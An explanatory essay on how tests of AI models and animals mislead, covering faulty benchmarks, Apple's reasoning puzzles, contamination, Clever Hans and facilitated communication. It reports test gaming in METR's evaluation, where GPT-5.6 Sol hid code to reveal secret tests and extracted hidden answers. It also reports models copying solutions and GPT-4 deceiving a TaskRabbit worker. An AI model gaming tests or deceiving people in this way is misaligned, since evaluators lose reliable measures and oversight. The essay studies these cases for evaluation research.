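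These percentages apply to the whole public set, because the filter covered all of it. But nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so the counts leave out any broken tasks among them. The engineers also saw only flagged tasks. If OpenAI had mixed in some unflagged ones, it could have checked how often engineers find fault with an ordinary task when they are looking for faults.

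Models can pass broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587, but by OpenAI's two counts only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of its passes must have been on broken tasks. Some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes, and a model can sometimes guess the detail that an overly strict test requires. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

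Faulty tasks may also be one reason why larger token budgets barely raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro in AISI's experiments, since extra work doesn't help a model guess the name of a function.

OpenAI sells models, so it benefits when a model's failure turns out to be the test's fault. It chose the 138 problems based on its own model's failures, and it has less reason to look for faults in the problems its models pass. Its findings are still credible because it published examples that anyone can check, and both audits also cast doubt on its models' successes.

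An outside audit gives similar figures. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews the whole set and judges 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because the descriptions were ambiguous or the tests too narrow. That range leaves out tests that are too lenient. Leaving those out of OpenAI's counts as well gives roughly 23% and 25%, close to the top of the range. The post says OpenAI's original recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro came out the day before, so this audit seems to have been finished months before OpenAI's own.

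### Errors in a mathematics benchmark

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in an even larger share of its FrontierMath problems, about a third. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right, but waited for people to check them before releasing new scores.

The corrected version of FrontierMath appeared on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, for a total of 42%. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems. If the expected answers to all 19 had been wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62% on Tier 4.

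Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leading at 88% on Tier 4. The models' ranking stayed much the same. Errors of this kind affect all good models in a similar way, so the old scores ranked the models reasonably well but were a poor measure of how much mathematics any of them could do.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the statement of one public sample problem contained a mistake. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written, but the expected answer was for the problem its author had meant to set.

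OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, so this benchmark isn't free of developers' interests either. But Epoch AI made the corrections, which raised every company's scores, and a competitor of OpenAI came first.

### Apple's puzzles

An audit can show that a question is faulty. It is less useful when people agree on what a model got wrong but disagree about which ability it lacked. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models break down completely once a problem becomes complex enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

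- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
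- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move, and a program checked each one. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

The models' accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to almost zero. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' ability to reason had fundamental limits, and newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic reported the finding.

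Within days Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Anthropic's model Claude Opus had written. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three people. Apple's researchers, Shojaee and colleagues, had set such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. They dropped those sizes in a revised version of their paper, saying that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" from six pairs upwards. They also replied, fairly, that the models had already failed on much smaller puzzles that do have solutions.

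Lawsen's other main objection was that the models had run out of room to write the Tower of Hanoi moves, and here the reply went wrong. It assumed that a model copies out its whole list of moves again at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at about seven disks, close to where the collapse began. Readers pointed out that the models did no such thing. The reply also gave a figure of 5 tokens per move while its formula used 10. In the corrected version, writing the moves once takes roughly

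$$T(n) \approx 10\,(2^n - 1)$$

tokens. Eight disks therefore need about 2,550 tokens and twelve need about 41,000, so a limit of 64,000 cannot explain a failure at eight.

In the corrected version, Lawsen argues instead that the models chose to stop, and quotes one that wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." This may account for some failures on large puzzles. But Apple's researchers found that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40, and choosing to stop doesn't explain an illegal move.

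According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that the reply had been a joke full of errors. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used this against people who had cited the reply as a refutation. The reply refutes very little about the Tower of Hanoi, but its objection to River Crossing is mathematical and holds whether or not the reply was a joke.

The reply also pointed out that errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it completes a puzzle of *M* moves with probability *p* to the power *M*. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a low, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse on a graph of success against the number of disks. At one error in 100 moves, a model would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 8% with eight, and almost none with ten.

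Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate per move, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Suppose it succeeded 97% of the time, which is about one error in 1,000 moves. At that rate it would have solved the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time, but it almost always failed. Its error rate rose as the puzzle grew, so the greater number of moves doesn't fully explain the collapse.

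Later experiments support this. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the disks and asked for only the next few moves, repeating this until the model finished the puzzle or made a mistake. Each answer was short, yet the model failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which tested up to eight disks, likewise found that no answer was cut off for length.

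The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have a solution, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs, which Apple's researchers had used to measure difficulty, was therefore a poor guide to it. Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, which Apple's researchers had used with three pairs. They had tested other models, so this does not show that their result was mistaken, only that not all reasoning models of the time failed in this way.

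The remaining disagreement is about which ability the Tower of Hanoi tests. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked. Lawsen ran few trials, and such programs are so common that the models' training data probably included many. Still, a model that can write the program has the method in some form. Apple's researchers found that putting the method in the prompt did not change the point at which the models' accuracy collapsed, which suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying it out.

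Writing out 255 moves without a slip is a heavy auxiliary demand if the test is meant to measure whether a model can find a method, but it is the right thing to measure if the ability in question is following a long procedure reliably. Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models run programs, and compared this to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The comparison is reasonable as long as the conclusion is about working by hand. Their results are good evidence that several models from 2025 could not carry out a long procedure step by step without tools, but much weaker evidence that those models could not reason. Only newer tests could show whether later models have the same weakness.

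### Three time horizons for one model

Even when a task is sound and everyone knows what the model did, the tester has to decide how to score it. In June 2026 the research organisation METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

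METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tester's choice therefore decides whether the model reaches 50% on tasks of this length.

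METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours for Sol. This rule is sensible for measuring how often the model does the work as instructed. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low as an estimate of what Sol can do.

Counting cheating as success has the opposite fault, since it credits the model with solving problems it cheated on. It also gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

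Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. This method also assumes that the model would have done about as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others. If it tends to cheat when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are the easier ones, and 71 hours is too high.

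METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. All of them depend on how well it detected the cheating, and any cheating it missed counts as honest success. It also believes that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, in which case different instructions might have produced different figures for the same model. Rerunning the long tasks with the loopholes closed would be more informative than any way of handling the existing attempts.

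METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of this review, and warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

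### People using a model

In the tests described so far, the model worked alone. But many people use these systems by asking for help, and the result depends on what they ask and what they do with the reply. A test of people using a model measures their combined performance, so a poor score does not show whether the person or the model was responsible.

In a trial of medical advice, Andrew Bean and colleagues tested language models both alone and with members of the public. The models did much better alone. They evidently had medical knowledge that their users were not getting, so anyone who judged the models' knowledge by the users' answers would have underestimated it.

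Several small losses can add up to a large one. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time when it has all the facts it needs. If 60% of users give it those facts, and 70% of users who receive the right diagnosis accept it, only about 38% of users will end up with the right diagnosis.

Users are not to blame for all of this. Patients leave out symptoms that turn out to matter, and a good doctor asks about them. Researchers who give a model a complete description of a case do that part of the doctor's work for it. A model that knows a lot of medicine but does not ask the right questions lacks a skill an adviser needs, and a test that supplies every fact will not reveal this. Comparing the two conditions shows that something goes wrong between model and user. To find out what, researchers have to read the conversations or change one side at a time, for example by training the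 users or instructing the model to ask more questions.

A laboratory trial published in 2026 had no model-only condition, because a language model cannot do physical lab work. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do practical work with or without help from AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI help, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

These percentages correspond to 4 out of 77 people and 5 out of 76, and a difference of one person is no evidence that the models made things worse. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 6, which would nearly double the success rate. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely for novices like these, with those models and that amount of time, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

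Because almost everyone failed, the trial is also weak evidence of what the models knew. A model may explain a procedure perfectly to someone who lacks the manual skill to carry it out. That skill is an auxiliary demand in a test of the model's knowledge of biology, but not in a test of whether a novice with a chatbot could do dangerous laboratory work. Even then, the failures are evidence only about novices, because an experienced biologist would already have the manual skill and might get much more out of the same model.

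## Success without the ability

In the trial of medical advice, members of the public who consulted a language model did worse than the model did alone. But help can also get a subject through a test it would otherwise fail. Tools, hints or a helper may bring out a hidden ability, or may produce right answers from a subject that lacks the ability.

Bayes' theorem gives the value of a pass as

$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{able})\,s}{P(\text{able})\,s + P(\text{unable})\,f}$$

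where *s* is again the chance that an able subject passes and *f* the chance that a subject without the ability passes. On the poor test from earlier, a pass raised the chance of ability from 50% to 86%. If a tester makes that test easier, so that 95% of able animals pass but so do 60% of the others, a pass raises it only to 61%. The easier test makes a failure more informative and a pass less so.

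To keep *f* low, a researcher has to guess how a subject might pass without the ability, block that route, and check whether the subject still passes.

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a forefoot. By 1904 he also appeared to read, spell, name musical notes and work out the day of the week from a date. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, a panel of 13 experts found no trickery. Hans could answer strangers when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was away, so von Osten was not secretly signalling to him. But the questioners might all have been signalling without knowing it.

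In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse by asking each kind of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
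| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst then used large blinders to find out whether Hans needed to see the questioner. When Hans could hear the questioner beside him but not see him, Hans got 2 of 35 answers right, or 6%. When the questioner stepped forward into view, Hans was right in 89% of 56 tests while still wearing the blinders. This positive control showed that the blinders themselves did not prevent him from answering correctly.

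Smaller blinders had given a misleading result. In 39 of 108 tests, it was unclear whether Hans had peered round them, and he was right in 72% of these. In the 25 tests where he clearly could not see the questioner, he was right in 24%. Von Osten counted both groups as tests without sight, which gave a combined score of about 53% and made it look as if Hans did not need to see the questioner.

The signal was a small movement of the head. People who had just asked a question leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began tapping. When he reached the right number, they unwittingly jerked their heads up, and he stopped. Once Pfungst knew this, he could make Hans give any answer he liked. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14. Hans responded accurately from up to three and a half metres away, but not at all beyond four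 and a half.

Popular accounts often get these details wrong. Horse Journals gives the 6% as the score when von Osten did not know the answers, but it comes from the test with blinders. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, says Hans read facial expressions, but Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back and still get correct answers. Raised eyebrows also seemed to cue the horse, but Pfungst could not rule out that the head moved slightly at the same time.

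Pfungst went a little too far when he concluded that Hans could not count. He had noticed that Hans never looked at the objects he was supposed to be counting, but Hans had no reason to look, since watching the questioner had always been enough. The experiments prove that Hans got his correct answers from the people around him, though they are much weaker evidence about what he could have learned from a trainer who gave no signals.

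### What rats heard and smelled

In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman praised a 1937 experiment by a psychologist named Young. Young had tried to teach rats to enter the third door along from wherever he released them, but they kept returning to the door where they had last found food. He made the doors look and feel alike, changed the smells with chemicals, and covered the corridor so the rats could not see the laboratory. They still found the same door. He finally realised that they were recognising places by the sound of the floor, so he set the corridor in sand. Feynman complained that later researchers ignored this and went on running rats as before.

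For decades nobody could find Young's experiment. In *Feynman’s Maze-Running Story*, Gwern Branwen argues that "Young" was probably Quin Fischer Curtis, who wrote theses on the subject in 1931 and 1936. The theses were part of a long programme of research by John F. Shepard, a psychologist at the University of Michigan.

Shepard's rats had learned mazes of up to 29 units, which seemed a remarkable feat of memory. Shepard suspected that their footsteps sounded different on different parts of the floor, and in 1929 he reported that they became confused when he used rubber flooring or swapped sections of the floor. Curtis covered a concrete floor with an inch and a half of sand, and his rats did substantially worse. He later found that a suspended mesh floor helped them least.

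No document directly connects Feynman with Curtis, and Branwen based the identification on the close resemblance between the experiments. A textbook describing Curtis's work was available while Feynman was at Cornell, and he visited Michigan in the late 1940s.

Feynman was right that psychologists hardly ever cited the work, but Shepard was partly to blame. He published about a page on floor cues in 1929, then spent decades perfecting his results. In 1959 he submitted a full account to a journal edited by Norman Munn, the psychologist who had once tested rats for colour vision. Munn rejected it because he believed people had long known about the floor cues.

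The rats in these experiments knew where they were, but the researchers mistook evidence of good hearing for evidence of a good memory for turns.

*Feynman’s Maze-Running Story* quotes another well-known case, described by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. The rats were smelling the paint, and they no longer seemed able to tell the colours apart once the researchers controlled for smell. Nicholas Rawlins, in whose Oxford laboratory this happened, told the story to one of Geirhos's co-authors in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019, but the account cites no published experiment and gives no figures. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that those rats were using smell, not that rats can't distinguish colours, since they have two kinds of cone.

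### Facilitated communication

Facilitated communication was an attempt to remove an auxiliary demand. Rosemary Crossley, who worked at an institution for disabled people in Melbourne, developed it in the 1970s for people whose physical disabilities often prevented them from speaking. A facilitator steadied the person's hand while they typed. Supporters soon used it with autistic people who did not speak, believing that many had normal intelligence but could not control the movements needed to express it.

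*The persistence of fad interventions in the face of negative scientific evidence* (Lilienfeld, Marshall and colleagues, 2014) describes how quickly the method spread after Douglas Biklen, a professor at Syracuse University, wrote about it in 1990. He reported that 21 people who could not otherwise communicate had typed sophisticated sentences. If he was right, earlier tests had badly underestimated them.

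Researchers could check who was writing the messages by controlling what each person saw. In one design, they showed the typist an object while the facilitator was either in the room or outside it, then asked the typist to name it. In another, they showed the typist and the facilitator different pictures without letting either see the other's. If the typist is choosing the words, she should name the picture she saw.

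In one of the first American studies, Wheeler and colleagues (1993) tested 12 residents of a centre in Schenectady, New York, with nine facilitators. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website critical of the method, reports that the facilitators firmly believed in it and that the researchers expected to show that at least some of the messages were genuine. The staff picked residents who already seemed to type well, used pictures of familiar objects, and gave the residents breaks when they were restless.

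Judges reviewed 180 trials and found no clear correct response to the resident's own picture. When the resident and facilitator had different pictures, the only correct names typed were for the facilitator's picture. Some of the typing was unintelligible, and some consisted of real words unrelated to the resident's picture, so Scientific American slightly overstated the result when it later wrote that what was typed was always and only what the facilitator saw.

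Other studies had similar results. Lilienfeld and colleagues count 19 well-controlled studies before 1999, with no successes in 183 attempts to validate the method. By the 3/*n* rule, the success rate was probably below about 1.6% under those test conditions.

Biklen and his colleagues objected that the tests were so confrontational and stressful that they stopped people from communicating. Other defenders blamed the difficulty many autistic people have finding words under pressure. These objections resemble Macphail's defence of his pigeons, and they deserve an answer for the same reason. Lilienfeld and colleagues reply that the same people had apparently typed well in front of television cameras, in graded exams and during interviews about sexual abuse. Stress might make someone type nothing or nonsense, but it can't explain how they name a picture that only the facilitator has seen.

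The facilitators were generally sincere and moved the typists' hands without realising it, much as people move the pointer on a Ouija board. They could still do serious harm. A 1994 review found about sixty cases in which facilitated messages accused parents or carers of sexual abuse. One father in New York State spent time in jail after a facilitator produced more than 200 accusations that nobody corroborated.

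These tests show that the messages came from the facilitators, but not that the typists had nothing to say or could not understand speech. Some supporters still argue that professionals should presume that a person who does not speak is competent. *Why we should not presume competence and reframe facilitated communication* (2022) replies to an article that made this case. A carer can sensibly talk to someone as though she understands, because little harm follows if she doesn't, but attributing a particular accusation to her requires evidence that she made it.

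### Test questions in the training data

A language model can get a test question right because the question and its answer were in its training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this problem, called contamination, happens. When developers collect text from the web, they may include the test files, or blog posts and teaching materials that explain the answers. They may also use similar questions in later training, sometimes deliberately to raise a score. Software that removes exact copies can miss paraphrases and translations.

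One way to detect contamination is to hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. A model that has never seen the question should rarely fill it in correctly if the hidden part does not follow from the rest. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 this way. All three guessed correctly much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written questions. They sometimes guessed correctly on the new questions too, perhaps because those questions followed a pattern, so a correct guess does not always mean that a model has memorised the text.

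Another method is to compare a model's scores on the original questions with its scores on paraphrases. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) used this comparison on 47 public models and found that contamination raised scores but seldom changed the models' rankings.

A model might also do worse on a paraphrase because the new wording is harder, so this method needs its own controls. The study included 74 small models trained under known conditions. Some had seen the test itself, some a paraphrased version, and others only the legitimate training questions. With these models, the researchers could check whether their method detected real leaks and avoided false positives.

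*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, on 20 benchmarks, some base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, reproduced complete questions and answers that were not in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for these questions, some scores fell substantially and the rankings changed.

The two studies tested different sets of models, and they also treated leaked questions differently. Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and can work out a share *a* of the questions by itself. If the leaked questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its score is

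$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

With *c* at 20% and *a* at 60%, the model scores 68%. If the tester gives no credit for leaked questions, it scores 48%, even though it could have solved many of them without seeing them first. Leaving those questions out gives the correct figure of 60%. Another model with an ability of 55% and no leaked questions would outscore it under the no-credit rule, so some changes in ranking may come from the rule. METR had the same difficulty deciding how to count the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

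Giving no credit is still a reasonable way to discourage developers from training on tests, but it is a poor way to estimate ability. New questions are better for that.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also succeed on questions it has never seen by using a rule the tester did not intend. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues looked for such rules using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 and models from Anthropic and Google the grids with each colour written as a digit, such as 8 for light blue, and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the new grid.

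When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 ignored orientation, gave a rule that did not fit the examples, and got the right grid by chance. Google's model used the numerical values of the digits that stood for the colours, which nobody looking at the coloured grids could have done.

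If a model gets 80% of the grids right and has the intended rule for 70% of those, it solves only 56% of the puzzles as intended. The rules the models stated are imperfect evidence of how they worked, but those rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced, including the wrong ones. An unintended rule that fits every example may also be a good solution. The best test is a new puzzle in which the intended and unintended rules give different answers.

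When the researchers gave the models pictures instead of digits, the models did badly, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged the size of the grid. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overrate the models on digits and underrate them on pictures.

Small changes to a task can also expose a narrow solution. Rushing recounts Gary Marcus's criticism of an early DeepMind system that learned the video game Breakout. Such systems often failed in tests that differed slightly from the game they had practised, so Marcus argued that this one had no concept of a wall or a tunnel, despite a widely seen video claiming it had realised that the best technique was to dig a tunnel through the wall. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found a weakness in Go programs that beat the best human players, and an opponent who knew about it could exploit it.

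Those programs could play Go, just as a person fooled by an optical illusion can still see. They beat nearly everyone who played normally, but their failures show that they had learned something less general than their admirers thought.

Mitchell argues that AI researchers should copy the methods of people who study babies and animals, especially their habit of looking for other explanations of a success. In her example, a 2007 experiment, babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Almost all of the babies then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred helpful behaviour.

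In 2012 a team led by Damian Scarf noticed that the climber had bounced up and down after reaching the top. When they made it bounce only after being pushed down, the babies preferred the hinderer. When it bounced in both scenes, they showed no preference. One of the original researchers, Kiley Hamlin, replied in 2015 that Scarf's changes might have hidden the climber's goal from the babies. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

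Even that does not prove that babies cannot tell helping from hindering, because they might notice the difference and not care which puppet they get. But after 17 years of criticism and repeated experiments, the original claim has little support left. Mitchell says this kind of exchange is unfortunately rare in AI, where conferences tend to dismiss repeated experiments as "incremental". No language model would still be in use after 17 years of study, but AI researchers can complete several rounds of criticism and repetition much faster than psychologists can, because a model is available at any hour and doesn't age between experiments.

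### What each mistake costs

The right balance between the two mistakes depends on what people will do with the result. Suppose that acting on an ability that isn't there costs *C*_false, and failing to act on a real one costs *C*_miss. If no other costs matter, acting is worthwhile when the chance that the subject has the ability exceeds

$$p^{*} = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

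If missing a dangerous ability would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, a developer should take precautions once the chance of that ability is above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

Rushing notes the concern that false alarms in safety testing might lead testers to hold back a useful system that poses no serious threat, or to chase imaginary dangers while ignoring the harm that language models already do. He also describes METR's report that GPT-4 had deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software. Mitchell objected that people had prompted and guided GPT-4 throughout, so the episode was weak evidence that it could deceive anyone on its own initiative.

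Her objection is the one researchers raised about facilitated typing. But the human help matters less if the question is what a criminal could do with GPT-4, because the criminal could give the same guidance. Anyone reporting such a test should state what the people contributed, so that readers can judge which threat the result is evidence for.

Claims about products need a higher standard of proof. Mitchell quotes AI researchers who complain that companies test their systems on narrow tasks and then claim broad abilities such as reasoning. They say this leads to bad decisions about policy and investment. A hospital that buys a system because it passed a medical exam may discover only later that the system can't do the work, so the hospital should want much more than a 5% chance that the ability is real.

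For animals, overlooking a real ability is often the more serious risk. If a zoo wrongly believes its elephant can't feel lonely, she may spend decades alone, whereas the opposite mistake means the zoo will pay for a companion she doesn't need.

These differences justify different decisions, but they should not change anyone's estimate of how likely the model is to have the ability. A developer can take precautions while believing that the model probably lacks it.

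### Whether to discount every success

Rushing wants to abandon the rule that an AI system's successes carry no weight without a theoretical reason to expect the ability. That rule is stricter than Morgan's canon, which lets an observer infer a higher faculty when no lower one explains the behaviour. The case for the stricter rule starts from the fact that people see minds too easily. In the 1960s, users became attached to ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, even though they knew it was a program.

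In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which Rushing describes, a very intelligent octopus secretly listens to messages between two people and learns to imitate one of them. It can keep up small talk, but it struggles when the other person asks about something new, such as how to build a catapult out of coconuts. Bender and Koller argue that its earlier success was no sign that it understood the words, because it had never connected them to the things they stand for.

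Rushing's reply is that this rule contradicts what its defenders believe about their own theoretical feature. Let *H* mean that a system has the ability, *E* that it passes the test, and *A* that it has the feature, such as a connection between words and things. The strict rule says that a pass alone changes nothing:

$$P(H \mid E) = P(H)$$

But its defenders also accept that a pass is good evidence of the ability when the feature is present, and that a failure is evidence against the ability when the feature is absent. Suppose that, among systems with the feature, 80% of those that pass have the ability, compared with 60% of those that fail. Among systems without the feature, the figures are 30% and 10%. The overall chance of the ability can then be 40% whether a system passes or fails only if 20% of the systems that pass have the feature, compared with 60% of those that fail. A chatbot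 that answered every question with nonsense would therefore be more likely to have the feature, a connection between words and things, than one that answered well.

This defeats the strict rule. Rushing also rejects a milder version, in which a pass counts for very little unless the feature is present, but his argument against it is weaker. He says it usually leads to the same absurdity or requires passes to be very common. Sceptics can avoid both results if they think the feature is rare and that systems without it gain almost no credibility from a pass. Bender and Koller seem to think something like this about language models.

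Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist whom Rushing counts among the supporters of the milder rule, applies it to failures as well as successes. She argues that until researchers understand how language models work inside, neither is much evidence about whether the models process language as people do. Her position is more consistent than dismissing only the successes, and it concerns a narrower question than whether a model can do a task.

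A pass is also much stronger evidence on some tests than on others, so a general discount is not useful. A right answer deserves very little weight if the question was leaked, but a lot if the question is new and offers no known shortcut. Rushing recommends considering the possible explanations for the behaviour and how likely each one is. On that approach, Hans's tapping was weak evidence of arithmetic while a questioner who knew the answer was in view, but would have been strong evidence if he had kept answering correctly without one.

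Rushing and Mitchell want AI researchers to work more closely with cognitive scientists. Rushing adds that the cognitive scientists may have to change their minds too. If a system keeps passing well-controlled tests without a supposedly essential feature, that feature may not be essential.
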